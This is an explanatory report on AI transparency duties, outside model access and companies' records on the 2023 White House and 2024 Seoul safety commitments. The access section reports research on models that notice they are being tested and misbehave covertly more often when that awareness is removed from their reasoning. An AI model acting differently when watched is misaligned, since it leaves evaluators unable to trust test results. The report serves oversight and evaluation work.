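# What AI companies must disclose, and to whom: transparency pledges, model access and the record of compliance

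## Who is owed information about AI models, and in what form

Lawmakers and companies use the term "AI transparency" to mean the disclosure of how AI companies build, test and safeguard their models. The companies hold nearly all of this information because they choose the training data, run the safety tests and are the first to learn when something goes wrong. People outside see the finished product and whatever the company publishes with it. Since 2023, governments have tried to give outsiders more information, first through promises such as those leading companies made at the White House that year, and later through laws such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, which covers the most capable models.

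Most of these rules fall on the *developer*, the company that trains a model. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to others, whether or not it trained the model. A hospital that buys a language model to summarise patient notes is a deployer. OpenAI is both a developer and a deployer, because it trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT. A deployer can pass on only the information it has, so the hospital can tell patients that software wrote the summary, but it can't tell them what the training data contained unless the developer has disclosed it. The heaviest duties concern *frontier models*, general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them.

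A developer may owe outsiders information about a model or access to it. A published test score is information, and readers have to trust that the company ran a sensible test and reported all of the results. *Model access* is permission to use or inspect the model, from sending it questions to examining its internal parameters, and it lets an outside laboratory run its own tests. Such testing is usually called *pre-deployment testing* when it happens before release.

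### The recipients

| Recipient | What it usually gets | What it can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The public, including the press | Published documents | Compare companies with each other and with their own promises |
| Users | Notices in the product, terms of use | Decide when to rely on an answer, or whether to use the product at all |
| Business customers | Technical documentation, contract terms | Check that the model suits their purpose and meet their own legal duties |
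| Regulators | Required reports and, on demand, internal records | Order changes, impose fines or go to court |
| Government testers | The model itself, often before release | Run tests that draw on state expertise, and warn the developer and ministers |
| Independent researchers | Mostly the public product | Find faults that the company missed, and publish them |

The two government testers mentioned most often are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

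These groups often receive the same facts in different levels of detail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) publicly summarizes an internal report on the model's safeguards. The full report, which includes details that could help an attacker, went to the company's safety advisers and informed its leadership's decision to release the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar split for outside audits, with a summary or redacted version for the public and the whole report for the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators. Security is a valid reason to withhold details, but only someone who has seen both versions can tell whether a cut protects the public or the company.

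### The main documents

A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what results count as dangerous and what it will then do. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which evaluates AI models. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models, nine set thresholds of dangerous capability, and eight name conditions under which the company would halt development. Because a company writes its framework before it knows how a given model will perform, outsiders can compare its later conduct with what the framework says.

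In a *system card*, or model card, the developer reports one model's tests, limits and safeguards, normally on the day of release. The card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, covers everything from jailbreak tests to the findings of outside evaluators. OpenAI has kept amending it, and on 22 September corrected its figures for a set of health questions after finding that it had misconfigured the test. SB 53 requires a *transparency report* when a developer releases a frontier model, and a system card can serve as one.

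An *incident report* describes something that has gone wrong, such as a theft of model files or a model acting outside its developer's control. It tends to go to an authority first and may never become public. *Critical safety incident* is SB 53's term for an event that a developer must report to the state.

A *training-data summary* describes the kinds and sources of material that a model learned from, without including the material itself. Copyright holders can use it to judge whether their work is likely to be in the training data, and testers can use it to guess what the model may know. Developers disclose little on this subject. In the Astra card, the company states little more than that its datasets were diverse and that it filtered them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that any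 frontier company had given even evaluators working under confidentiality more than an outline, such as which topics it had excluded and which risky ones it had kept.

### Levels of model access

How much an outsider can verify depends on how much access they have to the model and the company. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) set out the version of this argument that later work builds on. It took three terms from software testing, which are *black box* (the tester sends inputs and reads outputs), *grey box* (the tester sees some of the internals) and *white box* (the tester can see and alter everything). It added *outside-the-box* access for code, documents, data and the company's own test findings. The boundaries have since shifted. Casper and colleagues counted retraining as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put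 most of it under grey-box. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the British defence think tank RUSI asks developers, evaluators and policymakers to agree on one set of terms. It is easier to describe access by what the tester is allowed to do than by these labels.

At the shallowest level of access, the tester uses the public product as any customer would. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for this kind of testing because it is easy to repeat, carries less risk than deeper access, and produces results that match how the system would behave in practice. It concludes that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, but leaves open when an auditor needs more.

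At the next level, testers get the model without its safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous questions and answers and training that teaches the model to refuse. A developer can switch off the filters without undoing the training, so a tester needs to know which safeguards are gone. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, reserves the term "helpful-only" in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* for a version with neither the filters nor the trained refusals. The tester still sees only outputs, sometimes together with the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

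Permission to retrain the model, known as fine-tuning, allows deeper testing. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A tester who may retrain the model can therefore look for dormant abilities and estimate what the model could do if someone stole it or a customer retrained it through a paid service.

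Testers can also be given access to a model's internal parameters, which are the numbers set by training, and to the activity they produce while the model runs. The argument for this access is partly logical, because a tester who sends questions can show that a fault exists by triggering it, but no finite number of questions can show that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. A tester with queries alone can collect answers and look for bias, while one with access to the internals can check whether the model's internal state differs at all between a user who says he is conservative and one who says he is liberal. If no classifier can tell the two states apart, that is much stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers.

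A newer reason to give evaluators deeper access is that models can notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o3, and its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Written reasoning also gives an incomplete picture. Anthropic found internal signs of test awareness in 6.5% of cases with its model Mythos Preview, but the model put the thought into words in 0.8%. Apollo's business is testing models, so it stands to gain from wider access, but Anthropic produced its figures by examining its own model, with tools that outsiders mostly lack. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

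The deepest level covers internal records and staff as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues list incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes, decision logs and interviews with employees. Testing cannot reveal that a manager overruled a warning, or that a company is using a more dangerous model internally that it does not plan to release. Companies have so far shared little of this material. Charnock and colleagues mention one case in which OpenAI told an outside evaluator that the evaluator's findings did not contradict the company's own results, but did not share those results.

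Time also limits what outside evaluators can do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that in a week evaluators can run existing tests and find the obvious problems, but can seldom build new tests or repeat failed ones.

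Developers object that deeper access raises the risk of leaks. The concern is reasonable, because even the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can help an outsider work out its size and design. Casper and colleagues reply that testers can work on the developer's servers or premises under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors and nuclear inspectors do. Their reply is stronger for records and interviews, where other industries have long practice, than for remote white-box testing, where they say the tools still need research.

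### What a test through the chat product misses

Suppose an outsider with access only to the public chat product wants to know whether a new model could help someone do dangerous work in biology. The outsider asks hard laboratory questions, and the model refuses many of them. Each refusal could mean that the model cannot answer the question, or that it could but was trained not to.

The Astra card shows how much the difference can matter. OpenAI gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the kind people learn on the job. The model scored 63%, well under OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes, the score rose to 90%. The model got 38 questions right, held back on 16 and got 6 wrong. The expert baseline is 48 correct answers, so the model would reach it if it knew at least ten of the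 16 answers it withheld, but we can't tell from its replies whether it did.

Testers can correct for refusals, but the results are estimates. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the count, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. That figure is fair only if the model would have done as well on the questions it refused, which are probably the more hazardous ones. Refusals can also leave few questions to count. In another report, SecureBio found that two leading models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology test sets.

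Testers who have a version without safeguards do not have to guess what a model can do. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026, OpenAI had already switched off the filters, but the version meant for launch still refused outright to do one task, which concerned getting around a biosecurity check. The helpful-only version set the highest score SecureBio had recorded on that task. The method it found would be inconvenient to use in practice, so the score does not indicate an imminent danger, but an outsider with only the chat product could not have learned whether the model had this ability.

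The two versions sometimes perform similarly. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version 0.35. The gap seems to appear where the model refuses, which is on the subjects that worry people most.

Testing the public product is still the right way to check whether its safeguards work. After the limited release, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that anyone judging a model needs results both with and without safeguards, because what a model is capable of and how often it refuses dangerous requests vary separately. In their small test of 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same knowledge of hazardous chemistry,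 but GPT-4o complied with half of 39 dangerous requests and o1 with no more than 15%. When they surveyed the field in March 2025, outside evaluators mostly had access only to the safeguarded version. SecureBio's work for OpenAI shows that this has begun to change, at least when the developer is willing.

### The force of an obligation

Developers' willingness to share information is a weak basis for access. Casper and colleagues expected developers to limit what auditors see unless the law requires otherwise, so it matters a good deal whether a disclosure is legally required or voluntary.

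A pledge, or *voluntary commitment*, has the least force. It is a public promise that no law requires the company to make or keep, and the usual consequence of breaking it is bad publicity. A company policy is more specific and gives staff a standard to follow, but the company can rewrite it. All twelve safety frameworks in the METR survey allow for revision, and xAI's commits the company to very little because it covers procedures that the company "may utilize".

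A contract binds both parties, but a court can usually enforce it only if one of them asks. Most deep access to models depends on such contracts. Brundage and colleagues report that companies negotiate them case by case, that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Evaluators who hope for another contract also have a reason not to complain about the current one.

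A statute applies to every company within its scope, whether or not the company agreed, and a public authority can penalise a breach. Its usual weakness is vague wording. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they meet the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper largely because nobody had defined the term.

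A subpoena is a legal demand for particular records or testimony in an investigation or lawsuit. The recipient can contest it, but if a court orders compliance, refusing can be punished as contempt. A subpoena can be used to obtain the material that companies publish least, such as internal messages and drafts, and a summary is not an acceptable substitute. It tends to come late, when an authority already suspects that something went wrong.

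A voluntary disclosure can later become a legal requirement. Companies began publishing safety frameworks on their own initiative in September 2023, and sixteen companies pledged to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and "comply with" such a framework, so a developer that ignores its own framework may be breaking the law.

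Assessing any disclosure requires establishing what the company owed, to whom, and how binding the obligation was. It also requires establishing what the company delivered and when, and who outside the company had enough access to check.

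## The 2023 White House commitments and how companies scored on them

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises about AI safety to President Biden's administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. These were the first major commitments that leading AI companies made to a government. They were voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them.

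The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the eight promises in three pages. In short, the companies agreed to:

1. attack their own models to find dangerous abilities and other faults, which is known as *red-teaming*, and bring in outsiders to do the same
2. work toward sharing information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect the *weights* (internal parameters) of unreleased models against theft
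4. encourage outsiders to find and report faults, for example by paying rewards known as *bug bounties*
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example by watermarking them
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do and how people should and should not use them
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

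The promises on outside testing, information-sharing, fault reports and public reports are the ones that concern disclosure.

### What the wording left open

The July signers limited every commitment that mentions particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released. These commitments therefore did not cover the products people were using that summer. It is also unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day a new model is released. The first reading covers nearly every flagship model released since, while the second covers only a model that beats everything on the market. Under the second reading, the commitments would not apply to a company that stays slightly behind the leader.

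For the September signers, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies instead to models more powerful than the company's own best model so far, which brings in companies that trail the leaders. The administration also added that these signers would test models and share information "in a manner consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations", so a company could cite a confidentiality clause as a reason to withhold something.

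The companies promised a red-teaming programme "drawing on independent domain experts" for major releases. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described this as testing before release, but the commitment itself doesn't set a deadline for outsiders to finish testing or specify how much access they should get. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said whether senior managers would see the results before deciding on a release, or whether outsiders would test the final version of a model or an earlier one. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the companies also had not said who would audit them.

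The promise on information-sharing is even looser. Companies would "work toward" sharing information and would set up or join a forum that "can facilitate" it, so joining a forum might be enough even if nobody there shared anything. To encourage fault reports, a company could offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add its AI systems to an existing bounty programme. The text does not specify which faults a programme must cover.

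The public reporting commitment is the firmest of the four. The companies agreed to publish a report on every significant new model within scope, covering safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial testing results. But they agreed to disclose tests of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company decides what is responsible. The commitment also sets no deadline, so a report published weeks after the model would arguably comply.

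### How researchers turned the promises into scores

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had made public by 31 December 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven for each commitment, and took the wording of each indicator from the original text. A company earned a point if its own publications showed it had done what the indicator described, and no point if the researchers found no such document or found one that fell short.

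Wang and colleagues gathered evidence from blog posts, technical reports, model cards and company policies. They then used Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look for more evidence on each pair of company and indicator, and checked the links by hand. They excluded leaks and press reports. Two of the four authors separately scored all 480 pairs and agreed on 363 (75.6%). The whole team settled the rest by discussion, and attributed much of the disagreement to the ambiguity of the commitments.

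The companies promised to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. To score information-sharing with governments, Wang and colleagues turned this promise into four conditions. The information must not be public, it must concern one of those subjects, the company must share it mainly to make AI safer, and the company must take the initiative in sharing it through a lasting arrangement.

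OpenAI and Anthropic met these conditions because they gave new models to the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, before and after release. Google got no point because it mentioned conferences and other meetings but did not make clear whether it had told officials anything that was not already public. Salesforce had published more than 20 useful articles, but these did not count because anyone could read them. Cohere had taken part in a Senate forum, but it had not initiated the contact and the contact did not continue. Palantir does a lot of business with the US government, but sales contracts did not count. Two of the 16 companies earned the point, so the average on this indicator was 12.5%, and the point added 3.3 percentage points to each of their totals.

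The four conditions are stricter than the promise. A company that promises to "work toward" something has not promised a permanent arrangement by the end of 2024, so Google could fairly say that it had kept its word. But nobody could have scored the promise without some conditions.

### The results

| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
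| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 37% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
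| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average score is about 52%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, and two of the five it missed concern public reporting. The researchers judged that the o1 system card discussed various safety problems but did not fully describe the model's limitations, and that OpenAI's usage policies listed forbidden uses but not suitable ones. Anthropic earned all seven points for public reporting.

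Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three indicators. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Fault reporting by outsiders had the second-lowest average, 34%, with eight companies at zero. Wang and colleagues found this surprising, because a bounty attracts more reports if people know about it.

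The average score for red-teaming was 35%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks the commitment lists, which range from biological weapons to a model's ability to copy itself. Companies did better on public reporting, at 64%. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to market them, but far fewer published the results of safety evaluations or adversarial tests. Amazon, for instance, described several kinds of red-teaming without giving the results.

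### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not show that the company broke its promise. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, including their red-teaming procedures, but no other proof of what they did. Google's zero for detecting insider threats, for example, means only that it had not clearly said it had a detection programme for its Gemini models.

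How much this matters depends on the promise. A company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights, so the 17% average is weak evidence about actual security. Still, at least one company earned a point on each of the three indicators, so companies can disclose something without helping thieves. A zero on public reporting is much more damaging, because the company promised to publish, but only if the commitments cover the model. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model, and for Microsoft they used Phi-4, a small model that may never have met the July test.

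The scores also depend on how the researchers treated promises that hardly apply to a company. Eight of the 16 companies make no models that produce sound or images, and the researchers gave them full marks for watermarking by default. This is the main reason watermarking has the highest average, at 92%. Those marks account for four of Palantir's 11 points. Palantir does not develop frontier models either, as far as the researchers know, but the scores in the published abstract include its zero for weight security. The appendix to a longer version of the paper gives Palantir full marks for weight security, which raises its total from 37% to 47% and the average for weight security from 17% to 23%.

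Later signers had less time to act and to publish. That is a fair excuse for Apple, which signed only five months before the cut-off. But the September 2023 group had more than 15 months, against 17 for the first signers, and that difference can hardly explain why the September group averages 43% on the scores in the table and the first group 69%. The researchers guess that the first signers' businesses better matched the commitments.

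The six highest scorers are also the six companies that had joined the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body five days after the White House announcement. Some of the correlation comes from the scoring itself, because forum membership earned a company two of the four points for information-sharing. Without those points, the six would still average about 68%, well above everyone else.

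The scores don't measure whether the commitments changed anything, because a company gets the same point for a bounty programme it would have started anyway. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides child sexual abuse from detection.

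### The companies' own accounts

The companies reported good progress. In *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* (2024), published around the first anniversary of the commitments, Amazon counted more than 70 internal and external offerings developed in its work on responsible AI. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but earned no points for them because it did not say which risks they covered or how it had organised them. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limits. Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting, and gave points for information sharing only where a company shared more than it had already published.

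In July 2024, journalists at *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signers how they had acted on the commitments, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the answers as showing evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less evidence of information-sharing, public reporting or fault reporting by outsiders. Miller (2024) reports in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* that by November companies were still saying they were working to fulfil the commitments, while former employees and board members were warning lawmakers.

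A company's own description of its bug bounty may do little to settle whether it kept its promise, as a dispute over OpenAI shows. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses the companies' safety work, said a year after the signing that OpenAI's bounty excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for bounties, saying it had extended the programme to model issues and citing an OpenAI page from 2023. The page predates his comment, so a later change in the rules is unlikely to explain the difference. Stein-Perlman argued more broadly that the promise is so vague that a bounty with large exclusions "arguably complies".

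Transformer also repeats a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had squeezed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week. "We basically failed at the process," an insider said. Yes-or-no indicators are bad at detecting this kind of failure because a rushed test and a careful one can earn the same point. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that outsiders did not know exactly what the companies' red-teaming tested for, or what the results were.

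Wang and colleagues' favorite account was a web page on which Anthropic (2024) set out its voluntary commitments and what it had done about them. They stressed that the page does not prove compliance. Readers can, however, see which action the company believes satisfies which promise.

### The case for voluntary commitments, and the case against

The main argument for voluntary commitments is speed. Chamber of Progress' *AI Companies Agree to White House Principles* (2023) welcomed them as safeguards "while Congress works out a legal framework for AI regulation". The group represents the technology industry, but people outside the companies made similar points. Several told Transformer that commitments are more flexible than legislation and let policymakers test prototypes of later rules. Wang and colleagues add that companies can test different ways of meeting a promise, and can apply the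 same promise in countries with very different legal systems. Ee and O'Brien thought White House backing might also calm fears that competitors who share safety information are breaking antitrust law.

In July the administration called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", but Ee and O'Brien were unsure whether they would help or hinder regulation.

Critics doubted that companies would keep their promises under competition. Harris (2024), a former Meta employee, told the Senate Judiciary Committee about Facebook's decision in 2018 to show fewer viral videos. He said TikTok then drew users away, and Facebook and Instagram have since tried to win them back with much the same kind of video. He called the White House commitments positive but not enough. His social media analogy applies best to promises that could slow a company down or lose it customers,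 such as delaying a release to finish testing. It is less convincing for promises to report on a model's abilities, and every signer did publish something of that sort.

Wang and colleagues raise a different worry. A public promise can make it look as though a company is doing a lot when it has changed nothing, and the White House created no mechanism for checking. They make three recommendations:

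- The wording should state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has reached it.
- Each promise should be aimed at companies in a particular line of business, so that nobody asks a company without models to guard its weights.
- Companies should publish evidence of what they have done, for instance in a report six months after signing.

None of this requires a statute. A second set of White House commitments, made in 2024 to combat sexual abuse imagery, already set duties that varied by company.

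The prototype argument seems to me the strongest in favour, but a trial is useful only if someone measures the result. Four researchers measured this one, in a paper that appeared more than two years after the first companies signed. Even supporters of voluntary testing expected stricter arrangements to replace it. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that "eventually we're going to need external assessments with teeth".

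### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but not the commitments, which were the companies' own promises. The companies said they intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", but did not specify whose regulations. A company could now argue that the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 has released it from some of the commitments, though neither law covers all eight.

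Early in 2025, Anthropic removed several of the 2023 commitments from its website, including the pledges to share information on AI risks and to do research on bias, but left up its commitments on sexual abuse imagery. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the change, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Removing a pledge from a web page makes it harder for outsiders to find and check, though it does not amount to breaking the pledge. Anthropic (2026) still maintains its page on voluntary commitments and last updated it on 23 July 2026. In the summary at the top, the company mentions its experience with "multiple voluntary frameworks" without naming them.

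## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Ten months after the White House announcement, AI companies made a second set of voluntary promises, to the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen companies agreed to these Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Nine had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

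Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The White House signers had not accepted a deadline for any of their reports.

### What the companies promised

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in the policy archive AGORA, has eight numbered commitments. In the first six, the companies agree to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and to explain what they will do when a model approaches or crosses one. The strongest promise is in commitment IV, where the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds.

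Commitments VII and VIII concern disclosure. Under VII, the companies provide "public transparency on the implementation" of the first six commitments, with an exception for information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Under that wording, a company can't withhold something merely because it is commercially sensitive, but has to weigh the harm of publishing against the benefit to society. The company does the weighing itself, however, and doesn't have to explain its decision to anyone.

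Companies "should still share" the withheld detail with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate". A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters. None of the twenty signers has its headquarters in Britain, so the British government, which co-hosted the summit, has no claim to the detail as a home government. This is true even for Google, whose AI division, Google DeepMind, is based in London. A signer could still choose to treat the British government as a trusted party.

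Under commitment VIII, the companies agree to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments and academics help to assess the risks of their models, the adequacy of their frameworks and whether they follow them. Commitment VII's exception for risk and commercial secrets does not apply here. A company that used no outside testers could comply by saying so. Commitment VIII sets no deadline and does not specify whether a company must give an explanation for every model or only a general one in its framework.

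A separate paragraph repeats most of the White House list, including a promise to report publicly on models' capabilities and limitations. The Seoul text does not require a system card on the day of release. It applies only to frontier AI, defined as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company can argue that its second-best model is not covered.

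### Who published a framework

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, shows which signers had published the twelve frameworks available as of December 2025 and which had published none. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also gives a total of twelve.

| Position in December 2025 | Signers |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
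| Published a related document (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| Published neither (6) | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Ten of the sixteen original signers had a framework by then, and so did two of the four that joined later. Anthropic published first, in September 2023, and Google followed in May 2024. After an earlier draft, xAI published its framework in August 2025, about six months past the deadline, along with its first model card. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argued that the framework did very little to reduce risk.

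The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog group that later noticed Anthropic's deleted pledges, graded the sixteen original signers nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, and gave six of those ten an F. The highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. Some of the ten had published frameworks that the group thought inadequate, as Meta had shortly before the summit. The group credited several companies with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but found all the thresholds vague and incomplete, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

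Letter grades depend on the grader's standards, but METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks supports part of the criticism. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia set no thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, such as estimates of risk, so this doesn't prove that they broke commitment II. Cohere's framework also names no conditions for halting development or deployment, which is hard to reconcile with commitment IV. Only six of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds and conditions for halting both development and deployment: those of Anthropic, Google, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

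The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found more detailed safety frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. But it said the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

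### How companies rewrite their frameworks

The Seoul signers reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly. They have used this right often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them dating from February 2026 or later. Checking whether Anthropic followed its policy therefore requires knowing which version applied at the time.

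Version 3.0, of February 2026, was the most contentious. Under earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The organisers of a November 2026 statement against the company, reported in The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, cite Anthropic's decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute's top recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse changes in version 3.0, though it also called the framework comparatively detailed and noted its commitments to outside audits.

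In its February 2025 framework, Google argued for making such promises conditional on what competitors do. It wrote that some safeguards lose much of their value unless other companies adopt them too, and that its own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". If one company stops and its rivals carry on, one of them may still build the dangerous model, perhaps with less care. But under such conditions every company can wait for the others. Commitment IV also contains no condition about competitors, and a company does not change what it promised in Seoul by rewriting its framework.

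OpenAI had moved in a similar direction in April 2025. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that OpenAI's revised framework no longer covered a model's power to persuade people, and that the company would consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Some governance experts praised OpenAI for being open about its rules, while others found the changes alarming. OpenAI replaced that framework in May 2026, by which time California law applied to it.

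Laws have prompted some of the revisions to companies' frameworks. xAI (2025) issued a renamed framework on 31 December, the day before SB 53 took effect. xAI (2026) revised it on 30 June, using terms from the EU's code of practice.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing card

The best-known dispute over the Seoul commitments concerns a model that Google released six weeks after the Paris summit.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
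|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental through AI Studio, its site for developers, and to paying subscribers |
| Late March | Google opens the model to all users of its Gemini app |
| 2 April | A spokesperson says that a model card is "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | Google publishes the first model card |
| 28 April | Google adds results for dangerous capabilities |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report |
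| 29 August | British parliamentarians publish their complaint, and Google names some of its outside testers |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was a frontier model. In the launch announcement, *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) called it Google's most intelligent model and wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". A few days later, anyone with the free app could use it, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March*.

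When *Fortune* asked Google about the missing card, a spokesperson said the company had tested the model internally before release, but Google would not say whether it had given the model to British or American government testers (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google had shared earlier Gemini models with the British institute.

Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after releasing the model. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is seven pages long, and much of it covers the model's design, training hardware and scores on capability benchmarks. The safety results take up one small table comparing the model with the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. Violations of Google's text safety policies, for instance, fell by 3.6%, but the card doesn't give the older model's rate, so readers can't tell whether violations were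 rare or common.

In the model card, Google listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework among the evaluations it had carried out, but gave no results from them. These tests cover severe risks, the subject of the Seoul commitments. Google also mentioned no outside testers. It said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

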